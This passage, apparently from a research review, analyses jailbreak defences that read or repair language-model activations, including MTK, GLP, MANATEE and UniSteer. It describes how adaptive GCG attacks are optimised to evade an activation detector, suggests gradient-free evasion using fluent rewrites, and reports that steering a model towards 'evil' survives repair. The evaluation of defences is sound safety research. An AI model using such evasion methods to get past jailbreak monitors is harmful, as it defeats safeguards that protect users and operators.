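At 0.1%, MTK misses four attacks in five. It could still serve as a first stage that passes suspicious prompts to a slower check.

### An attack on the detector

Unlike the evaluations of most text purifiers, this one includes attacks designed for the defence. Positions in a sorted list change in jumps, so an attacker can't optimise them with gradients. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a smooth substitute. They adjusted a GCG string to minimise

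$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{jailbreak}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{evasion}}$$

where the first term is small when the model starts to comply. In what they consider the strongest version, the second term is small when the prompt's vectors are close to the harmless references and far from the harmful ones. MTK detected 85% of the resulting prompts on Vicuna and 76% on Llama 2. Equivalent attacks on four other detectors that read internal vectors brought detection down to between 0% and 28%.

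This is better evidence than a standard benchmark, but a stronger attack might still do better. A simpler version of the evasion term, with $\lambda$ at 0.9, reduced detection on Llama 2 to 29%, although it jailbroke the model only 21% of the time. In the strongest version, detection went from 95% to 76%, back to 95%, and then to 71% as $\lambda$ rose from 0.3 to 0.6, which suggests either a small sample or an unreliable search.

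The paper also estimates how often an attack both succeeds and escapes detection by multiplying the two rates. For the strongest attack on Llama 2, a 72% success rate and a 24% escape rate give 17%. This assumes that success and escape are independent, unless the detection rate was measured only on successful jailbreaks. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

Much of MTK's resistance may come from the jumps, which make the search harder but don't make evasion impossible. An attacker can search without gradients by having a language model write many fluent versions of a request and keeping those with the lowest scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack might keep a jailbreak among harmless neighbours in every layer.

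A prompt that initially escapes detection may still be detectable once the model begins to answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the hidden states from one generated token to the next and compares them with regions fitted to harmless and harmful instructions.

### Returning edited embeddings to the natural distribution

None of these detectors repairs anything. The closest successors to TMD's projection come from research on *steering*, in which a developer adds a fixed vector to a model's contextual embeddings to push its output towards a topic, mood or character trait. Strong steering often produces broken text, probably because the added vector moves the embeddings to places where those of ordinary text never lie. One steered model, for example, got stuck repeating a phrase about "the determination of the method".

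Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models to undo this. They ran web pages through two Llama models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and collected one billion token vectors from the middle layer of each. Their method, Generative Latent Prior or GLP, mixes each natural vector $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

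$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

A network learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$ from $z_t$ and $t$. This prediction determines which direction to move a noisy vector to make it more natural. To repair a steered vector, GLP rescales it, mixes it with noise at $t = 0.5$, and removes the noise in 20 small steps.

A simple case shows why this works like a soft projection. Suppose natural vectors are normally distributed along some direction with standard deviation $s$, on a scale where the noise has standard deviation 1. A perfectly trained model would then keep this share of a displacement in that direction:

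$$\frac{(1-t)\,s}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}}$$

At $t = 0.5$, the repair keeps 71% of a displacement in directions where natural vectors vary widely ($s = 1$) but only 5% in directions where they hardly vary ($s = 0.05$). It therefore keeps most of the movement along the manifold and removes most of the movement away from it. With less noise, at $t = 0.2$, the shares are 97% and 20%, so the repair preserves more of the original but also more of the damage.

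GLP's networks are far larger than TMD's generator, with 0.5 to 3.4 billion parameters, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on one graphics processor. For the smaller Llama model, Luo and colleagues compared 50,000 generated vectors with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which depends only on the averages and covariances of the two sets. The distance was 0.53 for the largest network, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real vectors. A small distance doesn't show that the network has learned a curved or disconnected shape, because sets with very different shapes can have the same averages and covariances.

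A test inside the language model is more convincing. Luo and colleagues added noise to natural vectors in the larger Llama model, restored them with GLP and let the model continue from the restored vectors. The model's prediction loss rose by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 when they reconstructed the vectors with a sparse autoencoder. With GLP, steered text also expressed the intended sentiment, individual feature or character trait more strongly at the same level of fluency. Networks trained with more computation gave better results.

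### Natural is not the same as safe

Luo and colleagues didn't test GLP as a defence, but one of their results shows why it might fail as one. When they steered a model towards "evil", one of several traits they tried, GLP made the model express the trait more strongly at the same fluency, because it removed the damage done by steering but kept the malice. Malice is common on web pages, so training a generator on them wouldn't lead it to remove malice as unnatural. For the same reason, GLP might not stop a fluent jailbreak from working.

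Steered vectors also differ from a jailbreak's vectors in that almost surely no prompt could produce them. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, building on the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely get different vectors. A jailbreak's vectors come from a prompt by definition, so a method that repairs vectors that no prompt could produce may have nothing to repair in a jailbreak.

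But the proof concerns exact matches and establishes little about distance. The vectors of all possible prompts are isolated points, so even a tiny step along a smooth manifold would almost surely land between them. The vector of a garbled GCG string does come from a prompt, but it may still be far from the vectors of text that people write. GLP could help measure that distance. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss might flag unusual vectors, but they leave testing this to future work. Comparing the loss for garbled attacks, fluent jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless prompts would show which attacks leave the natural distribution, much as Nguyen and Luu's distance test did for film reviews.

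### Projection towards harmless prompts

*MANATEE*, a defence on the ICLR 2026 programme, applies the projection idea directly to jailbreaks. It trains a diffusion model on the hidden states of harmless prompts to learn the direction in which such states become more common. When a new prompt produces unusual hidden states, the defence moves them in that direction. It needs no harmful examples and doesn't alter the language model. On versions of Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it reduced attack success by up to 100% on certain datasets while preserving the models' usefulness on harmless prompts.

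"Up to 100%" is the best case, so the average reduction and the reduction under an attack designed to defeat the defence would be better measures of its value. Learning from harmless prompts avoids GLP's problem with malice but makes the choice of those prompts critical. If they include few questions about crime or poison, the defence may alter a legitimate request from a novelist or a doctor. An attacker would look for a harmful request whose hidden states are already common among harmless ones. Either a refusal or a harmless answer after the correction would count as a failed attack, but a user whose legitimate prompt had triggered the correction would get an answer to something they hadn't asked.

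A generator that takes instructions might give the defender more control. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one on vectors from about 270,000 examples, each paired with a description such as "Be helpful". The generator edits a vector by partly turning it back into noise under a description of the current behaviour, then regenerating it under a description of the desired one. It can also classify a vector by restoring it under several descriptions and choosing the description that reproduces the vector best. Shi and colleagues tried this on toxic and non-toxic text.

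In principle, a defender could use the method to recognise a harmful request and move its vectors towards refusal. Shi and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, but not against jailbreaks. Such a defence would depend on whether the descriptions separate harmful requests, including those worded to look harmless, from harmless ones. It would no longer rely on harmful text being unnatural.
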